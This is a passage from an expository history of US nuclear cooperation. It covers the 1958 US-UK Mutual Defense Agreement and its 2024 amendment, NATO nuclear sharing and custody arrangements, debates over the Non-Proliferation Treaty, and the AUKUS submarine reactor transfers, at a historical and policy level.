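Weapon designers from the two countries met in Washington in late August 1958. The Americans described nine weapons that were in production or soon would be, giving the weight, yield, mechanical design and amount of nuclear material for each. The British described their existing and planned weapons, and ended with a talk on two small and "rather sophisticated" fission devices, one of which they had tested and the other of which they were about to test.

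British weapons work was further along than the Americans had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1958) concluded that Britain was advanced in both fission and thermonuclear weapons, and that some British advances would probably help the United States. One British participant recalled that the Americans called a recess at the second meeting after hearing about two of the British devices. Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had expected to do all the giving.

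At the second meeting, in Albuquerque in mid-September, the Americans handed over blueprints, material specifications and test data for several warheads, including the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb and the warhead for the new Polaris missile. The British gave similar details of a high-yield fission bomb already in service, a 2,200-pound thermonuclear bomb and several other designs.

The Atomic Energy Commission compared the two programmes and found that Britain's two-stage hydrogen bombs roughly matched the state of American knowledge in 1954 and 1955. In one area, which censors have deleted from the published report, the British knew as much as the Americans had known in 1956, or slightly more. They had also developed a technique with high explosives that was new to American designers. The Americans were interested in several of the British ideas but did not want to copy any complete weapon.

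British designers had done little to make their weapons "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at one point in the explosive would not set off a significant nuclear explosion. The Americans also noticed that the British did not seem to realise that bombs could use plutonium from power reactors, which stays in the reactor longer than weapons plutonium.

John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that the exchanges gained Britain two years of knowledge. His estimate fits the Commission's comparison, which put Britain three or four years behind on hydrogen bombs but not in every area. It also gives some support to the substantial progress test, since Britain had enough expertise to use the American blueprints and something to offer in return.

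Contact soon became routine. Two scientists from Los Alamos watched a British test at Christmas Island in September, and the Americans invited British observers to Nevada in October. Later that month the two sides compared intelligence on Soviet weapons. They later set up joint working groups on subjects such as electronics, high explosives and the handling of plutonium, and held "stocktake" meetings every six months to review progress.

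The working groups could discuss only what the president had authorised. A former British official recalled that between 1965 and the early 1970s presidents gave no new authorisations. Although the treaty remained fully in force, some discussions stopped, and in others the Americans could talk only about what earlier authorisations allowed.

### An American warhead in British bombs

Britain chose to adapt the Mark 28 and called its version Red Snow. It was lighter than Green Grass, the warhead Britain was then using in its Yellow Sun bomb, and needed much less fissile material. A Yellow Sun cost about £1.2 million with Green Grass and about £500,000 with Red Snow.

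Britain's Ordnance Board, which approved weapons for service, rejected the American design as it stood, and engineers had to change it to meet British safety rules. An existing weapons industry was therefore a practical requirement as well as a legal one. With the same drawings, a country without a weapons establishment like Aldermaston might have been unable to redesign the warhead or judge whether its changes were safe.

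Red Snow also made Britain more dependent on the United States. Britain lacked the resources to develop a wide range of weapons alone, and adapting a design already proved in American tests was cheaper. The Ministry of Defence still describes the British deterrent as "operationally independent", meaning that Britain alone decides whether to use it. Britain can keep that control and still rely on American designs, parts and materials to build the deterrent.

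### Plutonium for uranium and tritium

Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States 5.37 tonnes of plutonium in return for 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. The countries swapped a further 470 kilograms of plutonium for reasons that remain secret.

The trade suited both programmes because Britain's reactors produced plutonium, some of it as a by-product of generating electricity, while America had much larger enrichment plants. Britain used much of the uranium to fuel submarines rather than to make bombs.

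The small quantity of tritium mattered because a weapon needs only a few grams. If all 6.7 kilograms had arrived in 1960, radioactive decay would have left Britain with a little over 2 kilograms by 1979.

During the 1958 hearings, members of Congress objected to a proposal to credit Britain with $30 for each gram of plutonium, which cost Britain about $12 to produce. At that price, the credit for all the plutonium Britain later sent would have exceeded its production cost by about $97 million.

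Some of the plutonium came from Britain's civil power stations. The United States promised not to use this civil plutonium in its weapons programme, and said it was using the material for reactor research and to make californium, an artificial element. In 1962, however, American scientists exploded a device containing reactor-grade plutonium produced in Britain, to test the possibility that British designers had apparently overlooked four years earlier.

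Article III bis required the recipient to use material only for the purpose for which it was supplied. Because batches of plutonium are difficult to tell apart once a factory has mixed them, the governments agreed that a recipient could put mixed material to other uses if it kept an equal amount of its own for the original purpose. This lets inspectors check the quantity, but not what happened to particular atoms.

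### What Britain could no longer give France

Under Article VII, Britain could give a third country classified information it had received under the treaty only if the United States authorised the transfer or had already given that country the same information. The same limits applied to American sharing of British information.

If Britain combined American uranium with its own, the rule for mixed material let it keep back a weight equal to the American portion and transfer the rest. The rule has no equivalent for information. Once designers had used American data to improve a British warhead, they would have had to separate the American contribution from their own before sharing the design with anyone else.

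If a French laboratory had asked Aldermaston in 1970 for help making a lighter hydrogen bomb, Britain could not have offered the plans for Red Snow, because the design came from the American Mark 28. Britain might have offered work completed before August 1958, such as its early fission designs, but France already had fission bombs. Britain's more useful knowledge would have been newer, and after twelve years of joint working groups with the United States, it would have been hard to prove that any of it was purely British.

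In 1974, American intelligence analysts similarly judged that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology was based on what it had received from the United States, and that Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission. The 1958 agreement thus limited Britain's ability to supply others, even after it had become a more advanced nuclear power.

Britain also had political reasons not to help France. In a secret annex to their Bermuda talks of March 1957, Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed to follow a common policy on French nuclear ambitions. That October they decided neither to help nor to actively hinder the French programme. Britain might have refused France even without the treaty, but under the treaty it could no longer reverse that decision on its own.

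### The 2024 amendment

Article III bis had an end date, so the US and UK governments had to renew the provisions on materials and parts every few years. In 2014 they moved the date from 2014 to 2024, and on 25 July 2024 they signed an amendment that removed it. *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, describes this removal as the key change.

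The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) also allows Britain to supply naval reactors and fuel to the United States, as well as receive them. The information article now expressly covers unclassified data that either government restricts, including data under export controls. Each country, as recipient, waives most claims against the other. This replaces Britain's earlier promise to cover any American liability for the reactors it bought.

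British officials defended the amendment before a House of Lords committee that October. In the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Joe Pitt-Rashid, a director at the Ministry of Defence, said Britain had no current plans to supply reactors to the United States. He said that Britain received more material than it sent and that the treaty had saved it a lot of money, but he could not put a figure on either. When a member suggested that the United States subsidised Britain's nuclear forces, he agreed that it did on balance, but said Britain gave some subsidy in return.

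The committee was more concerned about losing its regular chance to examine the treaty. Pitt-Rashid first called many of the changes "housekeeping", but under questioning he withdrew that description of the removal of the renewal requirement. He said any future amendment would still come before Parliament. The old procedure had not guaranteed much debate, however, and Butler recorded that in 2004 the government declined to make parliamentary time for one.

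The treaty now supports work in three fields, according to the US Department of Energy: nuclear weapons, naval propulsion, and reducing nuclear threats such as terrorism. On weapons, Aldermaston deals mainly with the American laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They have recently worked together on the W93, a planned American submarine warhead, while Britain develops a replacement for its own. In 2023, Los Alamos quoted the head of the US nuclear security agency calling the two projects "separate but parallel". The countries can therefore share research and components while each remains responsible for its own warhead.

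### Does the agreement break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Critics make two legal arguments against the MDA. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* argues that the exchange conflicts with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons. It also cites a 2004 opinion by the lawyers Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, who thought it "strongly arguable" that renewing the MDA breached the duty to negotiate towards disarmament, because renewal implied that Britain would continue and even improve its nuclear programme. Seven members of Parliament raised the issue again in September 2024, as the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reported.

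The British government has a strong case that transfers under the MDA comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* notes that the MDA does not provide for the transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them. Designs, materials and non-nuclear parts are not complete weapons, and the treaty's ban on helping states make nuclear weapons does not cover help to Britain, which is a nuclear-weapon state.

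The government's answer on disarmament is less complete. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that the MDA was older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the two had always been consistent, and that Britain remained committed to negotiating in good faith. Asked what Britain had done in the previous ten years, he offered to write to the committee with details. He also cited Russian and Chinese nuclear expansion as evidence that prospects for disarmament were poor.

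The dispute depends on what the duty to negotiate requires. If it requires only sincere negotiations, Britain can maintain and improve its weapons while it negotiates, with or without American help. If it also forbids a nuclear power from strengthening its arsenal in the meantime, Britain's new warhead would be a problem even if Aldermaston designed it alone. The critics' case is therefore mainly about British nuclear policy, though the 2024 amendment gave them a new argument because the two governments now plan to keep exchanging weapon materials indefinitely.

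## NATO nuclear sharing: weapons stationed with allies but kept in American custody

Most of America's NATO allies had no nuclear weapons of their own in 1958, so they failed the substantial progress test and could not receive American weapon designs. The United States instead stationed finished weapons near their airfields and missile sites and trained their forces to deliver them.

An army usually has custody, control and use of its own ammunition. Custody means physically holding and guarding a weapon, control means deciding whether anyone may fire it, and use means delivering it to a target. In NATO nuclear sharing, Americans have custody and control of the weapons in peacetime, while allied crews train to deliver them. In a war, an allied pilot would carry an American bomb with no American on board, so custody would in practice pass to the ally during the flight.

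### The stockpile decision of December 1957

NATO's heads of government met in Paris two months after Sputnik. Time reported that Dulles offered intermediate-range missiles to allies that wanted them, but the warheads would stay in American custody. The allies agreed to stockpile warheads in Europe so they would be ready if war came.

The Atomic Energy Act prohibited anyone, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon, but it did not use the word "custody". Dulles seems to have introduced the word in his Paris offer, according to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). NATO's military headquarters then defined custody as enough American control that it would take "an act of force" to get a weapon without permission. The definition did not specify how much force, so a single armed guard might have been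 enough.

The United States required three agreements before it would station warheads for an allied unit. An agreement under section 144b of the 1954 Act let the Pentagon share secret information. A stockpile agreement settled who paid for storage, who guarded the weapons and how the Americans would release them. A technical arrangement between the two countries' armies or air forces covered everyday matters such as transport and maintenance. The president also had to approve sending the weapons abroad.

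The United States signed section 144b agreements with West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey in 1959, and with Italy in December 1960. *Agreement for Cooperation with Italy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1961), a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearing, shows that an Italian squadron could learn how to handle a bomb and what damage to expect from it, but that Italy would get no help designing or making one.

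Information about delivering a weapon overlapped somewhat with information about its design. In 1958 Congress amended section 144b to allow the sharing of "design information" that an ally needed for planning, training or delivery, according to the notes in the US Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. This was probably because engineers who attach a bomb to an aircraft need to know something about how it is built.

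Senator George Aiken asked what would happen if Italy's government changed. Senator John Pastore replied that the agreement allowed the United States to share information but did not require it, so Washington could stop at any time. Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, conceded that an unfriendly new government would still have whatever the old one had received.

### What congressional visitors found in 1960

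In November and December 1960, Holifield led a small group to see the weapons at more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In February 1961 he wrote to Kennedy on behalf of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and called the custody system "fictional".

In 1958 the Pentagon assured Congress that it would keep the nuclear components apart from the aircraft. Under new alert procedures that took effect in July 1960, NATO's supreme commander put two aircraft in each of the more capable allied squadrons on alert, ready to go within fifteen minutes, and some had complete American bombs attached. The congressional committee heard about the procedures only afterwards.

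Officials and legislators disagreed about when American custody ended. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading a bomb onto an allied aircraft created joint custody, which Congress had not authorised. Holifield was willing to call the arrangement American custody while the aircraft stayed on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". The State and Defense Departments maintained that the president could let an armed allied interceptor take off when an attack was imminent.

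Missiles raised the same custody problem. An American custodian kept the arming plug needed to fire a short-range Honest John rocket and inserted it only after receiving a verified order. The longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey had to launch too quickly for that, so they used a dual-key system, in which an American custodian and an officer of the host country each had to turn a key. The Pentagon's historians later wrote that American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

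The Pentagon also applied these rules to some Americans. As late as January 1969, National Guard units that ran air defence missile sites in the United States could not hold the arming plugs for their own warheads, because Guard members were not Defense Department employees.

At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962, Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander, that he feared sabotage, spying and a "Colonel's Revolt" in countries with unstable governments. One base had depended on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

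His group also found that allied crews had received little or no Restricted Data, even where a section 144b agreement was in force, so the Americans had protected information about the weapons better than the weapons themselves. In most cases the crews trained under the other arrangements and did not need the data.

### How the coded locks answered this

Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. In May 1961 he stopped sending more weapons for allied forces. He resumed in April 1962, on the understanding that the Atomic Energy Commission would develop permissive action links as fast as it could.

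Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, had suggested the device during the 1960 tour. It was a switch inside the weapon that blocked the arming circuit until someone entered a code. A headquarters away from the base could hold the code and send it with the order to fire. In an early version, two custodians had to plug a decoder into the bomb and each enter the part of a four-digit code that he knew before the crew could arm the weapon. An ally that seized a locked bomb could not use it unless its engineers found a way around the lock.

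Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the available equipment in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Many bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get the coded switch. Some older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Custodians would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for artillery shells and short-range missiles, in safes designed to destroy their contents. Wiesner did not yet have a solution for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon meant for use near the front.

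Wiesner thought the locks would deter soldiers from firing without orders and would probably stop a deranged individual. They could not guarantee that a weapon would stay useless if a foreign government seized it and had time to work on it. That would require a self-destruct mechanism, which did not yet exist.

The protection also depended on who had the code. Commanders could keep it at a distant headquarters or give it to the American custodian at the base. A custodian with the code could prepare the weapon as quickly as before, which would help if communications failed but would bring back much of the risk that the locks were meant to remove.

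In June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest of five options for putting locks on nuclear weapons in NATO. It covered the weapons of both American and allied forces, cost about $23 million and was due to finish in August 1964. Holifield's committee had wanted locks on weapons near allied troops but saw no need for them on American ships. Lemnitzer warned that American forces could be unable to use their weapons if an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes.

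Kennedy also tightened the rules on training in October 1962. He barred the Pentagon from giving an ally Restricted Data on a weapon unless the United States intended to station that weapon for the ally, because a training programme was hard to stop once it had begun.

### Releasing a bomb today

The current procedures are secret, but NATO's public statements and the declassified rules show roughly how a release would work. Suppose Russia has invaded a Baltic state and NATO's commander wants a Dutch F-35A from Volkel air base to drop one American bomb.

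The request would go to the Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every ally except France. NATO says a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit political approval and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. But only the president could release the American bomb. His order would pass down the American chain of command to the US unit at Volkel, whose members would check that the order was genuine. They would then take the bomb from its vault, unlock it with a code that no Dutch officer holds, and hand it over for a Dutch pilot to fly the mission.

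The Netherlands can refuse to take part in a nuclear strike but cannot start one. It would have an aircraft and a trained pilot, but no usable bomb unless the US president agreed. If the Dutch government refused, the president could not order its pilot to fly, though he could send an American aircraft instead. Once a Dutch pilot had taken off with an unlocked bomb, the lock could no longer prevent its use, and the Americans would have to rely on recalling him.

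### Deterring Moscow and discouraging a German bomb

In 1954 the United States decided to make nuclear weapons available to NATO, partly because the alliance's European members had not raised the conventional forces they had promised. If Soviet tanks crossed the German border, allied units could strike them with nuclear weapons within hours. American officials also hoped that Moscow would take the threat of a nuclear response more seriously if Europeans would help carry it out.

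The other motive was to keep allies from building their own nuclear weapons. American officials worried most about West Germany. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but in 1957 and 1958 its defence minister discussed joint nuclear work with his French and Italian counterparts. Nuclear sharing gave West Germany a role in nuclear defence without an arsenal of its own. NATO still says the arrangements help prevent proliferation in Europe.

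Nuclear sharing is only one possible reason West Germany never built a bomb. The country had also promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, hosted hundreds of thousands of allied troops, and had a strong interest in not provoking either superpower. Its restraint is consistent with NATO's claim that sharing helped prevent proliferation, but doesn't prove that West Germany would have built a bomb without the arrangement.

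West Germany and Italy at first accepted the weapons without asking when or how the Americans might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. Italy later wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. Britain already had written understandings with Washington about decisions on nuclear use. Records published by the Archive show that the two governments kept these secret so that other European allies would not ask for the same.

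### From a shared fleet to a shared committee

The United States tried to satisfy the allies with a Multilateral Force. In the version it promoted from 1963, NATO would own 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with sailors from several countries on each ship. West Germany would help pay for the fleet and share in commanding it, but no country would individually own any of the fleet's ships or missiles. The United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles.

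The Multilateral Force was a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews of mixed nationality. One such crew served on an American destroyer as a trial, but few governments wanted the fleet. France opposed it, Britain proposed a different force, and the Soviet Union said the fleet would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The plan also did little for allies that wanted more say over the use of the weapons, since the United States would keep its veto. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the plan in December 1964.

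NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group two years later. Its members discussed targets, the circumstances in which NATO might use nuclear weapons, and how the allies would consult each other. West Germany had a permanent seat from the start. The group gave allies influence over plans before a war but no ownership of the weapons, so it was easier to reconcile with the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating.

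### Does nuclear sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Accounts of those negotiations differ. PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, describes a dispute over the transit and control of weapons that stalled the talks for almost three years, until the two sides set it aside. William Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) argues that the two governments deliberately worded Articles I and II so that NATO's arrangements could continue. Either way, Moscow knew when it signed that American bombs were in Europe. A Polish study cited by Pacific Forum (2025) covers the Soviet Union's own plans to supply the Polish army with nuclear weapons in a war.

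The United States bases its case on Article I, which prohibits transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. Washington argues that the treaty permits whatever it does not mention, including joint planning and training. Critics can reply that Article I also prohibits transferring control "indirectly" and helping a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to acquire it. Training Dutch pilots to drop American bombs could count as such help. But the training gives the Netherlands no control over a bomb until the president releases it, so the American reading seems more natural in peacetime.

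The United States also argues that stationing a weapon abroad does not transfer it. This holds if Americans guard and control the weapon. The argument would have been much harder to defend in 1960, when allied aircraft carried American bombs that had no coded locks. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the locks had made the argument more credible.

The most disputed step is the handover of an American bomb to a Dutch crew, which looks like exactly the transfer that Article I prohibits. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, the United States answers that the treaty does not apply in times of war. American officials said the treaty would no longer be "controlling" after a decision to go to war. They had general war in mind, and a defender can add that a treaty meant to help avert nuclear war has little purpose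 once one begins.

But the treaty contains no exception for war. It lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, which suggests its drafters expected states to leave formally. It is also unclear how large a war would have to be to release members from the treaty. If NATO used one bomb to stop a regional invasion, most of the world would still be at peace, and few governments would accept that every other member was free to acquire nuclear weapons.

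Other states also had little chance to object before they signed. The United States showed its interpretation of the treaty to the Soviet Union and its own main allies in 1967, but the public learned of it only during the Senate's hearings in July 1968, after dozens of countries had signed. Defenders can answer that many other countries joined later, knowing of the interpretation, and that the issue attracted little attention until after the Cold War. This long acceptance supports the American case, but it is stronger evidence that members tolerated the stationed bombs than that they agreed to the bombs being handed to allies in wartime, which has never happened.

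Van Hooft (2026) notes in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that Russia now accuses NATO of violating the treaty, and that China and many countries in the Global South also criticise the arrangement. Russia has weakened its objection by making a similar arrangement with Belarus, which it defends mainly by pointing to NATO's practice.

### Bombs, bases and aircraft in 2026

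The United States still has about 100 tactical nuclear bombs at European bases, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026) gives the same figure and identifies the weapon as the B61-12, a guided bomb that replaces older versions of the B61. American engineers have certified the B61-12 for the F-16, the Tornado and the F-35A.

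| Host country | Base | Aircraft for the nuclear mission |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Kleine Brogel | Belgian F-16s, with F-35As to follow |
| Germany | Büchel | German Tornados, with F-35As to follow |
| Italy | Ghedi and Aviano | Italian Tornados and F-35As at Ghedi; American F-16s at Aviano |
| Netherlands | Volkel | Dutch F-35As |
| Turkey | Incirlik | None based there for the mission |

*The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) counts Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among the countries that operate nuclear forces in Europe, but lists Turkey only as a host. It also describes a growing role for nuclear weapons since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, after two decades in which governments had mostly tried to reduce that role.

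Some counts include Britain as a sixth host because of Lakenheath, an American-operated base in eastern England. In November 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* found that workers were still building the security perimeter there, but did not establish whether the bombs had already arrived.

The list of hosts may grow. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Washington was open to stationing nuclear-capable aircraft in more countries, and The Aviationist (2026) named Poland and the Baltic states as the allies most involved in the talks. In *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, Alberque called the headline "clickbait" and thought the story probably meant that the allies had received a report in May on changing the sharing arrangements to strengthen deterrence.

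In 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35As able to carry American nuclear bombs. The purchase would bring it back into NATO's nuclear mission and reverse its 1990s decision to remove nuclear weapons from the Royal Air Force. El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026) describes this as a second British contribution to NATO's deterrent, alongside the missile submarines. In July 2026 the government was still deciding how many aircraft the mission needed and how to refuel them, according to Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission*. The RAF's own tankers cannot refuel an F-35A in flight.

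Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits transfers of nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", including nuclear-weapon states such as Britain. Giving a bomb to a British pilot in wartime would therefore need the same American reading of the treaty as giving one to a Dutch pilot. Under the current plan, the bombs would also remain under American control. The British prime minister could order a submarine to fire British warheads without asking Washington, but could not order an RAF pilot to drop an American bomb unless the president had released it. Bowen argues in *The UK’s return to ‘the sub-strategic nuclear game’* that Britain should have a second nuclear system of its own.

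## AUKUS: transferring submarine reactors as sealed units

A country that supplies a naval reactor gives up custody of it at once, because the submarine's crew has to run it every day, often thousands of kilometres from the country that built it. American nuclear bombs stored in Belgium, by contrast, can stay under American guard until a war begins. Before the AUKUS partners agreed to supply Australia, which has no nuclear weapons or nuclear power stations, the United States had accepted such a transfer only for Britain, in 1958.

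### Why reactors were guarded like warheads

A diesel-electric submarine has to surface or raise a mast regularly, because the engines that recharge its batteries need air. A nuclear submarine can stay underwater for as long as its food and crew last, as Jones explains in *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion* (2021). One that carries missiles can survive an attack that destroys every base on land, if the enemy cannot find it.

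Enemies find submarines largely by listening for them. Vice-Admiral Ted Horlick, the Royal Navy's chief engineer, said that at low speed most of a nuclear submarine's noise came from its propulsion machinery (Horlick, *Submarine Propulsion in the Royal Navy*, 1982). Drawings of the pumps, turbines and mountings could therefore help a rival navy work out what to listen for.

Building a reactor small enough for a submarine is also hard, as Britain found in the early 1950s. Its only enrichment plant supplied the bomb programme, so the designers had to plan for uranium with about twice the natural share of uranium-235. That made the core 18 feet across, while they believed the American core was about 6 feet across. The planned submarine grew from about 2,500 tons to about 5,000, and the project stopped in 1952. The British finally settled in 1955 on the type the Americans already had at sea,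 a compact reactor cooled by pressurised water and fuelled with highly enriched uranium. By Jones's account, choosing the wrong design first delayed serious work on water-cooled reactors by four years.

American law classed reactor secrets, like warhead secrets, as Restricted Data, but in 1958 Congress set a lower bar for sharing reactors than warheads. The president had to find that the exchange would promote American defence without unreasonable risk, as the Congressional Research Service explains, but the ally did not need to have made substantial progress in nuclear weapons, a requirement Australia could not have met.

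### The plant sold for HMS Dreadnought

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, visited Britain in August 1956 and again in May 1957. The next month nineteen British visitors spent two and a half weeks at American reactor sites and shipyards. After they returned, they changed their fuel design from steel to zirconium, which needed little more than half as much fissile material.

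By January 1958 Rickover's staff were spending so much time on British questions that he suggested Britain buy a complete plant. He asked Admiral Louis Mountbatten, the head of the Royal Navy, whether Britain wanted to satisfy its pride or build a nuclear submarine as quickly as possible. Mountbatten chose speed, and they settled the matter in five minutes, according to *UK Nuclear Submarine efforts 1946*, a history by NR-HA, a private association of supporters of the American programme. The British Treasury approved the £8 million purchase in February.

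Rickover preferred to sell the plant from the submarine Skate, which the US Navy had already proved at sea. The British wanted the newer S5W plant from the Skipjack. It delivered 15,000 horsepower to a single propeller shaft, compared with 6,600 for the Skate's plant, and the US Navy planned to use it in its own missile submarines. The British got it after some heated negotiation.

The sale needed a change in the law, which Strauss requested from Congress in May 1958. The Joint Committee made the plan public in June, as shown by *Submarine Engine*, a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past. A British company would buy the plant from an American one under a commercial contract. Three British engineering firms formed Rolls-Royce and Associates in January 1959 to handle the purchase from Westinghouse, the American manufacturer.

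Under Article III of the Mutual Defense Agreement (UK Government, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 1958), Britain would get one complete propulsion plant with spare parts, and the classified information needed to design, manufacture and operate such a plant. For ten years the United States would also sell Britain enriched uranium for the reactor, at the price American users paid, and allow the sale of replacement cores. The two governments would exchange information on reprocessing the used fuel, including how to design and run reprocessing plants. Britain accepted liability for any damage once the equipment had left the United States.

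In his *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom for Cooperation* (1958), Eisenhower approved transferring one submarine reactor plant and ten years of fuel. The limit suited both sides because Britain intended to build the later reactors itself.

### How Britain went on to build its own

Vickers started building Dreadnought in June 1959 and launched it in October 1960, and the Royal Navy commissioned it in April 1963. Meanwhile, British engineers kept working on a British reactor at Dounreay in Scotland. The purchase of the American plant had put that project at risk. The navy told the engineers to stop work on the core and its controls until they had learned from the American plant, and it had to persuade the Treasury that a British prototype was still worth paying for. The government decided that later submarines should use British reactors.

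The British copied the principle, but the engineering was still difficult. In September 1963 pipes at Dounreay began to leak at the welds, and within weeks the engineers had found twelve leaks. They could not find the cause, and the plant had 1,658 welds of the same kind, so early in 1964 they decided to replace all the piping. They also had to replace pipes in HMS Valiant, the first submarine with a British reactor, because of the same fault, and they had to borrow some of Dreadnought's spare valves to finish it.

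The Dounreay reactor first ran on 7 January 1965, with a core developed from the American design. The submarine Valiant entered service in 1966. Rolls-Royce supplied the reactors for all 32 nuclear submarines that Britain had built by 2021 except Dreadnought. Jones found that Britain improved these reactors without American help until the 1990s, when the two navies began exchanging senior engineers. Britain's newest reactor, the PWR3, includes elements of the one in America's Virginia-class submarines.

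Jack Edwards, the scientist who led the early British research, later said that Britain would have managed alone. He thought the submarine would have been inferior and about two years later, but would not have depended on "the whim of the U.S. Congress". That may be optimistic. Valiant used American design codes for its pipework and still came three years after Dreadnought, although the urgent programme to build missile submarines also delayed it. Horlick thought Britain could not have met its 1963 target without the purchase, but also that the Americans might not have offered it if Britain had done no work of its own. In 1958 Britain had a large new enrichment plant, a team of reactor scientists and companies ready to manufacture the parts, so one complete reactor plant and its drawings were enough to help it build the rest.

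### From announcement to treaty, 2021 to 2025

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021, together with an 18-month study of how to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Australia gave up its plan to build French-designed conventional submarines.

On 22 November 2021 the three governments signed an agreement to share reactor information, which took effect in February 2022. The UK Government's *Agreement UK USA Australia Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2021) covers what a country needs to know to design, manufacture, operate, regulate and dispose of military reactors, but does not allow any transfer of equipment or fuel. The agreement let Australian officials study what owning a reactor would involve before anyone had decided which submarine to buy. It would have expired at the end of 2025 at the latest.

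The leaders announced their plan on 13 March 2023. The United States would first sell Australia three to five Virginia-class submarines. Britain and Australia would then each build a new type, the SSN-AUKUS, from a British design with American technology. Under the 2023 timetable, Australia expected one used Virginia in 2032, another in 2035, and reportedly at least one new one in 2038.

Transferring the hardware required a second treaty, which the three governments signed in Washington on 5 August 2024. An Australian parliamentary committee received 260 submissions on it and held four public hearings that October. The Australian government had not consulted the public beforehand, citing national security. The committee supported the treaty in the Parliament of Australia's *AUKUS treaty*. The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2025, three days before President Joe Biden left office,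 and runs until the end of 2075.

### What the treaty transfers

The treaty, published as the UK Government's *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024), covers information, equipment and fuel. The information can concern any part of a naval reactor plant, including its manufacture and repair. Equipment means the plants themselves, spare parts, and the tools and shore facilities needed to test and maintain them. Australia receives fuel only inside welded power units. The treaty limits the total fuel to what the planned submarines need, so Australia cannot build a reserve.

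Australia buys all of this and pays a fair market price for the uranium, based on what comparable enriched uranium sells for. If a particular type has no commercial market, Britain and the United States decide the price between themselves.

Almost every transfer is optional for the supplier. The treaty states what Britain and the United States "may" send, on terms acceptable to them, and the American president can still refuse to sell the submarines. In a separate, legally non-binding understanding, the two suppliers accept that they should not "unreasonably withhold" information, material or equipment. The understanding also says that helping Australia must not degrade their own naval reactor programmes.

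Britain's part of the supply also depends on the United States. Under the 2024 treaty, information that the two countries exchanged under the 1958 agreement is still treated as belonging to the country that first sent it. The SSN-AUKUS will use a reactor from the PWR3 family, which has American elements, so Britain cannot share the whole design with Australia on its own authority.

In return, Australia has promised to put only conventional weapons on the submarines and not to use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive or research on one. It must account for all the nuclear material and store it only in places the three governments have agreed to in writing. It may not make its own naval fuel or buy any elsewhere. American law required several of Australia's commitments, so Australian negotiators could not have bargained them away. These include international inspection, a ban on onward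 transfer without consent, and an American right to recover the equipment if Australia conducts a nuclear test.

| | Britain, 1958 | Australia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor plants | One | Enough for all the planned submarines |
| Fuel | Uranium and replacement cores for ten years | Only inside welded power units |
| Information for designing and making the plant | What Britain needed for the plant it bought | What the suppliers choose to share |
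| Information on reprocessing naval fuel | Yes | No |
| Making its own naval fuel | Allowed | Prohibited |
| International inspection | Not required | Arrangement required before any fuel arrives |

The difference over reprocessing still holds. The current text of the US–UK agreement, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, allows the two countries to exchange information on reprocessing any type of naval reactor fuel.

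### Security, liability and spent fuel

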